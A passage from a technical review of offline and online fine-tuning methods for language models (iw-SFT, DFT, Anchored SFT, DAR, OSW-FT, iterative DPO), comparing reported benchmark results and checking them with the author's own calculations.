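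The language-model experiment with iw-SFT used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, trained on 1,000 carefully chosen reasoning examples. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, iw-SFT scored 66.7% and plain SFT on the same examples scored 56.7%, a difference of three of the 30 problems (own calculation). On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, iw-SFT scored 64.1% and plain SFT scored 60.6%. Their scores on a broader mathematics test were almost equal.

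The method also follows the theory only loosely, because the examples came from another company's model. That model's probabilities were unknown, so Qin and Springenberg used the starting model as π_ref instead. The weights therefore measured how much more likely each example had become during training and did not correct for the examples having come from a different model.

A robot-control experiment tested the effects of graded rewards and the ratio separately. In a simulated kitchen task, plain SFT on selected data scored 45.6. Sampling the better examples more often, which is a form of reward weighting, raised the score to 58.2. Adding the ratio raised it to 61.8, but this gain was smaller than the spread across the three training runs.

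### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which *On the Generalization of SFT* introduced, is simpler because it needs no reference policy. It multiplies the SFT loss for each token by the token's current probability:

−Σ_t π_θ(y_t|x, y_{<t}) log π_θ(y_t|x, y_{<t}),

where y_{<t} stands for the earlier tokens and training treats the first factor as a constant. The gradient is that of the probability itself, so DFT maximises the average probability of the training tokens instead of their average log-probability.

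*On the Generalization of SFT* argues for DFT by rewriting SFT as reinforcement learning in which the model samples its own responses. The reward is 1 for an exact match with the demonstration, and a factor of 1/π_θ corrects for the sampling. The paper concludes that demonstrations to which the model assigns low probability produce excessively large gradients. *GFT* (2026) interprets SFT the same way and also attributes high variance to it.

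The rewriting is valid, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. SFT takes its responses from the dataset, so it never samples a rare match and gives it a huge weight. The gradient on a training token's logit has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it never exceeds 1. DFT multiplies this gradient by p, which reduces it from 0.5 to 0.25 for a token with a probability of 0.5, and from 0.99 to 0.0099 for a token with a probability of 0.01 (own calculation). DFT therefore differs from SFT mainly in that it nearly ignores tokens to which the model assigns a low probability.

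DFT also leads to a different policy from SFT. If the same context continues with one token in 60% of the training examples and another in 40%, SFT learns the 60:40 split. DFT maximizes the average probability of the training tokens, which is highest when the policy always gives the first token (own calculation). Consistent with this, DFT made some training tokens much more likely and others less likely, whereas SFT raised probabilities fairly uniformly. The least likely tokens after DFT were mostly punctuation and common connecting words.

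*On the Generalization of SFT* trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 worked solutions and averaged its scores on five mathematics benchmarks. The average rose from 15.92% before training to 18.01% with plain SFT, 30.28% with iw-SFT and 31.58% with DFT. When the training data were the model's own correct solutions, DFT reached 35.43%, ahead of GRPO at 32.00%. When the 7-billion-parameter version was trained on the worked solutions, iw-SFT beat DFT, 39.60% to 37.15%.

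Part of this gain may come from less random sampling rather than better reasoning. The scores are averages over 16 solutions drawn at temperature 1, which samples each token with the probability the model assigns it. If each token has a 0.5% chance of being an error that ruins the solution, 13% of 400-token solutions avoid one, compared with 67% if the chance is 0.1% (own calculation). A method that concentrates probability on the model's most likely tokens would therefore raise the score even if the most likely solution stayed the same. Comparing the methods at a low temperature would help separate the two effects.

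The weight had to be applied to each token. When *On the Generalization of SFT* instead weighted each response by its overall probability, the model scored 15.75%, slightly below the untrained model. Even if every token in a 200-token response has a probability of 0.9, the response has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ (own calculation), so most examples had almost no influence. Weighting by the geometric mean of the token probabilities gave 17.21%.

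DFT fails when the model has something new to learn. On Natural Questions, a set of factual queries from real users, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, but DFT lowered it to 30.14%. An unfamiliar fact starts with a low probability, so DFT gives it a small weight.

### Anchoring the policy

In their work on Anchored SFT (ICLR 2026), Zhu and colleagues trace DFT's failures to drift. In their analysis, DFT corresponds to a q that favours successful responses to which the policy already assigns high probability. Training raises that probability, which further increases the weight of these responses. The policy then learns from a shrinking part of the data, and the effective sample size falls.

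They also claim to prove that DFT has a strictly tighter bound than SFT whenever the successful responses differ in probability. But the proof compares the two bounds after dropping their constants, which differ. If B and C count as successes in the toy example and A as a failure, the true average reward at the reference policy is 0.5. The full SFT bound is also 0.5, while DFT's is looser, at 0.29 (own calculation). Drift is a real risk with DFT, but the theorem does not explain why DFT improves mathematics scores.

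Anchored SFT keeps DFT's weights and adds a penalty for leaving the starting model:

DFT loss + λ KL(π_ref‖π_θ).

The penalty has the reference policy first, the opposite order to the one in RLHF, so it becomes very large if the model stops using a token that the starting model often uses. In the example with a 60:40 split, if the starting model gives the two tokens equal probability and λ = 0.05, the value used in most of the experiments, training settles at 89:11 instead of 100:0 (own calculation). The penalty therefore reduces the collapse but doesn't restore the 60:40 split in the data.

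The table gives average accuracy as a percentage, with the number of training examples in the headings. The medical and programming results are for Llama 2 7B, and the mathematics results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Medicine, 10,000 | Medicine, 100,000 | Mathematics, 10,000 | Mathematics, 100,000 | Programming, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.38 | 31.38 | 12.61 | 12.61 | 20.3 |
| SFT | 33.37 | 35.71 | 16.73 | 19.15 | 26.4 |
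| SFT with a KL penalty | 30.95 | 31.85 | 16.79 | 19.22 | – |
| DFT | 29.19 | 38.06 | 27.77 | 26.04 | 19.8 |
| Anchored SFT | 42.03 | 39.98 | 28.75 | 30.50 | 27.0 |

In medicine with 10,000 examples, neither DFT's weights nor a KL penalty helped alone, but combining them, as Anchored SFT does, raised the score by more than 10 points. In mathematics, most of the gain came from DFT's weights, and with 30,000 examples DFT scored slightly higher than Anchored SFT (27.66 against 27.18). In programming, the advantage over SFT was no more than a point.

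Some of the comparisons look unreliable. In the medical tests, SFT cut the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from 72.92% to 33.84%, while Anchored SFT raised it to 78.59%. A fall that large suggests that the learning rate for SFT was unsuitable at this size. If so, the anchor mainly prevented damage from steps that were too big. The paper's tables are also inconsistent. In the medical test with Llama 2 7B, DFT scores 29.19 in one table and 25.97 in another, and iw-SFT scores either 36.34 (better than SFT) or 33.04 (slightly worse).

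The anchor requires keeping a second model in memory, which raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes and training time by about 24%. Zhu and colleagues avoid most of the extra memory use by training only a small set of added parameters, which they can switch off to recover the starting model. This version used 41 gigabytes and scored 39.45% on the medical tests with 10,000 examples.

In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a different team, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), limit drift with PPO's clipping instead of a fixed anchor. Their loss stops raising a token's probability once that probability is 28% above its value under a recent copy of the policy, and resumes when training updates the copy. This slows the policy's drift without tying it permanently to the starting model.

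They trained two instruction-tuned models on long mathematical solutions for about ten passes. Under SFT, the policy's entropy (how varied its choices are) dropped after each pass. Clipping prevented these drops, but a KL penalty did not. With Llama 3.1 8B, the clipped version scored 35.93% on mathematics, close to SFT's 36.80%. On other tasks it averaged 59.25%, compared with 50.49% for SFT and 52.70% before training. About half of that lead comes from one instruction-following test, on which SFT cut the model's original score by more than half. Without that test, the lead over SFT is 4.2 points for Llama and 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B (own calculation).

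## What changes when new responses are sampled during training?

Sampling from the current policy adds new responses during training, whereas careful weighting can only make better use of a fixed set. The drawback is slow text generation, which offline methods avoid. A simple loss is enough for the new samples. In several tests, discarding the bad ones and running SFT on the rest preserved a model's earlier abilities much better than SFT on a fixed dataset.

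### What a fixed dataset leaves out

A response that never appears in the data has no term in the reward-weighted loss, however high its reward. If the reference policy gives an excellent answer once in 1,000 attempts, eight samples have a 0.8% chance of including one, and 64 samples have a 6.2% chance (own calculation). Lowering β doesn't help, because it only redistributes weight among responses already in the data.

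DPO has the same gap. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove that the DPO loss does not depend on how a policy divides probability among responses outside the data, as in the earlier example with labels for only A and C. They also prove that the change in a response's probability is proportional to how often the response appears in the data, so a few excellent responses in a large dataset have little effect.

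According to the same theorem, DPO leaves the probability of an unseen response unchanged, but this is only approximately true because probabilities must add up to one. If a step on "C preferred to A" raises C's logit by 0.1 and lowers A's by 0.1, B's probability goes from 0.300 to 0.308 (own calculation). Shared parameters can change it much more. Kim and colleagues found that a response similar in meaning to the preferred one clearly gained probability. But the data don't show whether an unseen response should become more or less likely.

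A suitable loss can make the optimal policy independent of which model wrote the responses. For the optimal policy π*, r(x, y) − β log [π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] is the same for every response to a prompt. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts the trained policy in place of π* and minimises the variance of this quantity across responses to the same prompt. The minimum is π* for any source of responses, provided that every possible response can appear. With two responses per prompt, the gradient equals that of reward distillation up to a constant factor.

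An ordinary policy gradient with a KL penalty lacks this property. In a small simulation with responses from π_ref, Tang and colleagues found that it failed to reach π*. The toy example at β = 1 shows how this can happen. A has an advantage of −0.7, and the samples keep coming from π_ref, so the pressure to lower A's probability never weakens. The KL penalty for dropping A is finite, so training drives A's probability to zero, although π* gives it 0.179 (own calculation).

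### Filtering, fine-tuning and repeating

The simplest online method samples several responses to each prompt, keeps the good ones, runs SFT on them and repeats the process with the updated policy. Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT, 2023) keeps the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Reinforced self-training (ReST, 2023) keeps every response above a threshold and raises the threshold over time. Both are reward-weighted SFT with weights of 0 and 1. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) describes RAFT as approximately on-policy reinforcement learning, where "on-policy" means the responses come from the current policy.

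The effect of repeated rounds depends on the filter. In the toy example, keeping the best of four responses raises C's probability to 0.59 after one exact round and 0.97 after two, the same as one round of keeping the best of 16. With a threshold of 1, B has probability 0.60 and C 0.40 after the first round, and more rounds change nothing because every response already passes (own calculation).

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that a fixed pass-or-fail filter also makes the smallest change to the policy that leaves only passing responses. Of all distributions q that contain only passing responses, the filtered one minimises KL(q‖π), where π is the policy that generated the samples. For the threshold of 1, this divergence is 0.69 (own calculation).

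### Where repeated weighting leads

With exponential weights, by contrast, the policy keeps drifting towards the highest-reward response. Every exact round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them, so after t rounds the policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(t r(x, y)/β). This is the optimal policy for a penalty of β/t. In the toy example, two rounds at β = 1 therefore give the same policy as one round at β = 0.5, and after five rounds C has 99% of the probability (own calculation). A larger β slows the drift but does not stop it.

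Errors in the reward model compound in the same way. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, as in the case considered earlier, the average over-estimate after t rounds is t times the average after one round (own calculation). Fresh samples don't correct this, because the same reward model scores them.

### Pulling towards two policies

Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR), which He and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, keeps the repeated weighting but adds a pull back towards the starting policy. In round t it maximises

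E_{y∼π}[A(x, y)] − β[α KL(π‖π_0) + (1 − α) KL(π‖π_t)],

where π_0 is the starting policy, π_t is the current one, and α is the share of the pull that goes towards the start. The two penalties combine into a single penalty for leaving a blend of the two policies, so the usual formula for the optimal policy applies:

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x)^α π_t(y|x)^(1−α) exp(A(x, y)/β).

The samples come from π_t. Dividing the right-hand side by π_t gives the weight on each response's log-probability:

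(π_0(y|x)/π_t(y|x))^α exp(A(x, y)/β).

The exponential factor is the weight from advantage-weighted regression. The ratio reduces the weight of responses that have become more likely since training began. Both factors are positive, so the loss is still a form of weighted SFT.

With exact updates and fixed rewards, it is possible to work out where DAR ends up. The baseline in the advantage cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, so every policy along the way has the form π_0(y|x) exp(c_t r(x, y)), rescaled to add up to one. The update then becomes

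c_{t+1} = (1 − α)c_t + 1/β, with c_0 = 0,

which gives c_t = [1 − (1 − α)^t]/(αβ). As t grows, c_t approaches 1/(αβ), so the limit is the RLHF optimum with a penalty of αβ (own calculation). The table shows C's probability in the toy example at β = 1 (own calculation):

| Share of pull towards the start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (repeated weighting) | 0.529 | 0.801 | 0.925 | 0.990 | 1 |
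| α = 0.1 | 0.529 | 0.781 | 0.900 | 0.975 | 0.9999 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.529 | 0.685 | 0.748 | 0.789 | 0.801 |
| α = 1 | 0.529 | 0.529 | 0.529 | 0.529 | 0.529 |

He et al. argue that PPO has to stay close to both the starting policy and the current one, so it cannot reach high-reward policies that DAR can. With exact updates, however, ordinary RLHF with a penalty of αβ reaches the same policy as DAR. DAR's advantage must then come from how it trains, such as more smoothly, rather than from the final policy.

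The algorithm used in practice also departs from the formula by dividing advantages by their standard deviation in the batch and capping each weight at 20. The division strengthens the effect of the reward as the policy's responses become more alike. In the main experiments, α was 0.1 and β was 0.05, so a response with a ratio of 1 reaches the cap when it is 0.15 standard deviations above average. If advantages are normally distributed, 44% of responses get the maximum weight and another 44% get less than 1/400 of it (own calculation). At these settings, DAR is close to a filter that keeps above-average responses.

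The cap on weights also cancels much of the pull towards the starting policy. A response one standard deviation above average keeps the maximum weight until it is about e¹⁷⁰ times as likely as under the starting policy (own calculation). The pull still has some effect, perhaps through responses near the average. When He and colleagues set α to zero, the model wrote needlessly long responses, 8% of which never ended.

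### How well does DAR work?

The main experiments covered summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. He and colleagues started from Qwen2-7B after SFT and used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge responses during training. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model's responses with those of the starting model on 1,000 test prompts. RLOO, one of the baselines, is a policy-gradient method that subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The table gives win rates for the best checkpoints, averaged over three seeds:

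| Method | Summaries | Helpful | Harmless | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, offline | 67.2% | 81.3% | 77.9% | 75.5% |
| SimPO, offline | 64.6% | 86.5% | 68.3% | 73.1% |
| DPO, online | 78.5% | 88.9% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| IPO, online | 76.3% | 88.2% | 84.9% | 83.1% |
| SLiC, online | 78.3% | 91.5% | 84.0% | 84.6% |
| PPO | 72.9% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 78.8% |
| RLOO | 77.6% | 88.0% | 85.0% | 83.5% |
| GRPO | 83.0% | 86.9% | 85.5% | 85.2% |
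| DAR | 98.3% | 93.2% | 85.8% | 92.4% |

DAR also needed about half as many labels as the online preference methods. A second set of runs used Qwen2.5-7B, with a different model to score responses and GPT-5.1 as the final judge. DAR averaged 82.6%, ahead of RLOO at 76.7%, GRPO at 75.2% and PPO at 65.0%.

DAR's lead comes mostly from summarization, where it beat the next-best method by 15.2 points in the first set of runs and 11.3 in the second. On the dialogue tasks it never led by more than two points (own calculation). Differences in tuning may explain some of the gap. The search for DAR covered four values of β and five of α, which allows 20 combinations, while PPO and RLOO had five settings each and GRPO had six. Online DPO, IPO and SLiC used another team's published settings.

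The results don't isolate the benefit of the second penalty either. Adding it to PPO raised the win rate on helpful dialogue from 80.9% to 88.4%, or to 90.4% when PPO's clipping stayed on. But these versions were also trained with three times the learning rate. Their values of αβ were 0.006 and 0.009, compared with a penalty of 0.03 for ordinary PPO (own calculation), so they could move further from the starting model.

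He and colleagues also plot reward against KL divergence and conclude that DAR achieves higher reward at the same divergence. However, they measure divergence differently for DAR, using the blended divergence from its objective, in which the distance from the starting policy has a weight of only a tenth. If each update is small, the actual distance from the starting policy is nearly ten times the plotted value (own calculation).

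A separate test used a reward model trained on human preferences and started from Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Here β was 0.5, so the weights were more graded. The win rates are length-controlled results on AlpacaEval 2 against the starting model:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, GPT-4 | MT-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo | Minutes per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 8.33 | 7.77 | – |
| Repeated filtering and SFT | 49.8% | 8.38 | 7.84 | 11.8 |
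| RLOO | 52.3% | 8.41 | 7.89 | 12.7 |
| GRPO | 50.5% | 8.43 | 7.86 | 12.9 |
| DAR | 54.2% | 8.54 | 7.93 | 12.5 |

In the helpful-dialogue runs, DAR took 2% less time than GRPO (own calculation), which suggests that a simpler loss saves very little time when training has to generate text. VAR saved much more time over GRPO because it doesn't sample new responses during training.

DAR's lead over RLOO on AlpacaEval 2 is about two points, and 805 questions give a standard error of up to 1.8 points (own calculation). The comparison with repeated filtering is the most relevant here, but it is uneven because filtering kept the best of four responses and made one update per batch, while DAR made four updates. The main experiments, where DAR itself was nearly a filter, did not include this baseline.

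The evidence on stability is more favourable. When He and colleagues optimised the same objective with a policy gradient, the reward rose and then collapsed, while DAR's runs stayed smooth. The policy-gradient version used DAR's settings without the cap on weights, so separate tuning might have prevented the collapse.

### Sampling only to set the weights

Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning (OSW-FT) samples from the current policy but never trains on the samples. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, start with expert solutions to questions whose answers a program can check. For each question, the model makes two attempts, and the SFT loss on the expert's solution gets the weight

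1 − (share of the model's attempts that are correct).

The weight is 1, ½ or 0. It estimates the advantage of a correct answer, which is the answer's reward of 1 minus the model's success rate, so training concentrates on questions that the model still gets wrong. Because the expert supplies the response, the model can learn a solution it would never have found by sampling, and filtering its own responses can't achieve this.

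The method gave mixed results on Qwen3 models trained on 10,000 multiple-choice questions. GRPO used eight attempts per question:

| Model and test | Before training | SFT | OSW-FT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, MATH-500 | 22.0% | 24.2% | 24.2% | 36.2% |
| 0.6B, GPQA | 14.1% | 15.7% | 20.2% | 26.8% |
| 1.7B, MATH-500 | 56.4% | 52.2% | 57.4% | 59.4% |
| 1.7B, GPQA | 25.8% | 17.2% | 26.3% | 28.8% |
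| 4B, MATH-500 | 69.6% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 71.4% |
| 4B, GPQA | 10.1% | 27.3% | 32.3% | 30.3% |

GRPO did better than OSW-FT with the two smaller models but worse with the largest. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. Many of the differences on that test probably reflect how reliably a model outputs its answer.

OSW-FT also makes smaller updates than SFT, which could explain part of its gain. SFT made the 1.7B model worse on both tests, so almost any reduction in step size might have helped. Wen and colleagues checked this by training the 0.6B model with random loss weights that had the same average as OSW-FT's. It scored 21.4% on MATH-500, against 24.0% for OSW-FT with the same number of attempts. They did not run this check on the larger models, where the loss weights fell much further during training.

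### Iterative DPO

DPO can also use new samples. In each round, the current policy generates responses, a person or model labels them, and DPO trains on the new pairs. Iterative DPO usually also makes the latest policy the new reference. If each fit is exact, updating the reference this way produces the same drift as repeated weighting, because each round adds r/β to the log-probabilities before rescaling (own calculation). In the comparison with DAR, online DPO kept its original reference.

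Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, ran three rounds of iterative DPO on Llama 3.2 3B with helpful dialogues. A reward model labelled the pairs, and they flipped a share of the labels at random. Their own method replaces the latest policy as reference with a weighted average of the parameters of all the policies so far. The table gives win rates against the SFT model:

| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, averaged reference |
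|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

Fu and Xue conclude that errors accumulate because each round inherits a damaged reference. The row with 70% flipped labels doesn't support this, because most of its labels favour the worse response and a model that learns from them should get worse. In the row with 10% flipped, nine labels in ten still favour the better response, so with unlimited data every round would improve the model. The decline in round 3 of that row therefore suggests over-fitting to individual labels.

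That decline is only 1.8 points on 1,000 test prompts, which chance could explain. The decline was larger on prompts from another dataset, from 57.4% to 51.1%. Averaging the reference also helped by 6.9 points (own calculation) when no labels were flipped, so label noise can't be the whole problem. Like DAR, the averaged reference still pulls the model towards earlier policies, which may be why it helps.

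### Does the sampling or the loss matter more?

The comparison by He and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the effect of sampling new responses. Moving DPO from offline to online training raised its mean win rate by 8.2 points, while the three online preference losses differed by only 1.5 points (own calculation). Tang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which offline methods needed far fewer resources but generally improved the model less.

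Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two factors more directly by looking at forgetting, the loss of old abilities during training on a new task. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on chemistry questions with four methods:

| | Responses from the current policy | Responses from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Good responses only | SFT on correct samples | SFT |
| Good and bad responses | GRPO | SimPO |

SFT on correct responses sampled during training behaved much like GRPO, which also samples during training. Both reached the same accuracy on the new task as SimPO and ordinary SFT, which used fixed datasets and behaved much like each other, but with less forgetting. The source of the responses therefore mattered more than whether the loss had negative weights.

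Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with larger models. They trained on instruction-following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown) and measured accuracy on other tasks, including safety tests. SFT used correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. REINFORCE had rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, so it only ever raised correct responses. Each cell gives the gain on the trained task and the average drop elsewhere, in percentage points:

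| Model and task | SFT: gain / drop | REINFORCE: gain / drop | GRPO: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
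| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

The choice of loss still affects how well the model learns the new task. With Llama on Countdown, GRPO produced eight times the gain of REINFORCE, although both caused almost no forgetting. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference except for Llama models trained on IFEval, so the penalty is not the main protection against forgetting.

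SFT on correct responses sampled once from the starting model caused much more forgetting than GRPO for a similar gain. Lowering the learning rate reduced both the forgetting and the gain. When Chen and colleagues instead generated new responses at the start of every epoch, as RAFT does, two Qwen models matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. Sampling once per epoch may therefore provide most of the benefit of sampling at every step.

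The two teams disagree about what causes forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute it to the KL divergence between the original and trained policies, measured on the new task. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% with language models. In the image experiment, SFT on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues found that the relationship did not always hold in their setting.

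Their result for SFT on the starting model's own responses is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Filtering out the failing responses gives the distribution that Shenfeld and colleagues prove is closest to the starting policy, so a model that fits it exactly should forget very little. The likely explanation is that SFT on a limited sample fits those particular responses rather than the distribution they came from. Fresh samples make this over-fitting harder. The proof also uses the opposite KL direction from the one that best predicted forgetting, and the direction that best predicted forgetting is infinite for a policy that never gives a failing response.

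### What do published training recipes use?

Developers often combine these methods. Olmo 3 (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. DeepSeek-R1 (2025), a reasoning model, was trained with GRPO. Between two stages of reinforcement learning, its developers also sampled responses from the model, kept the good ones and ran SFT on them. This kind of filtering is the simplest form of reward weighting. Chen and colleagues call SFT on a model's own correct responses the typical first step when there are no human labels.
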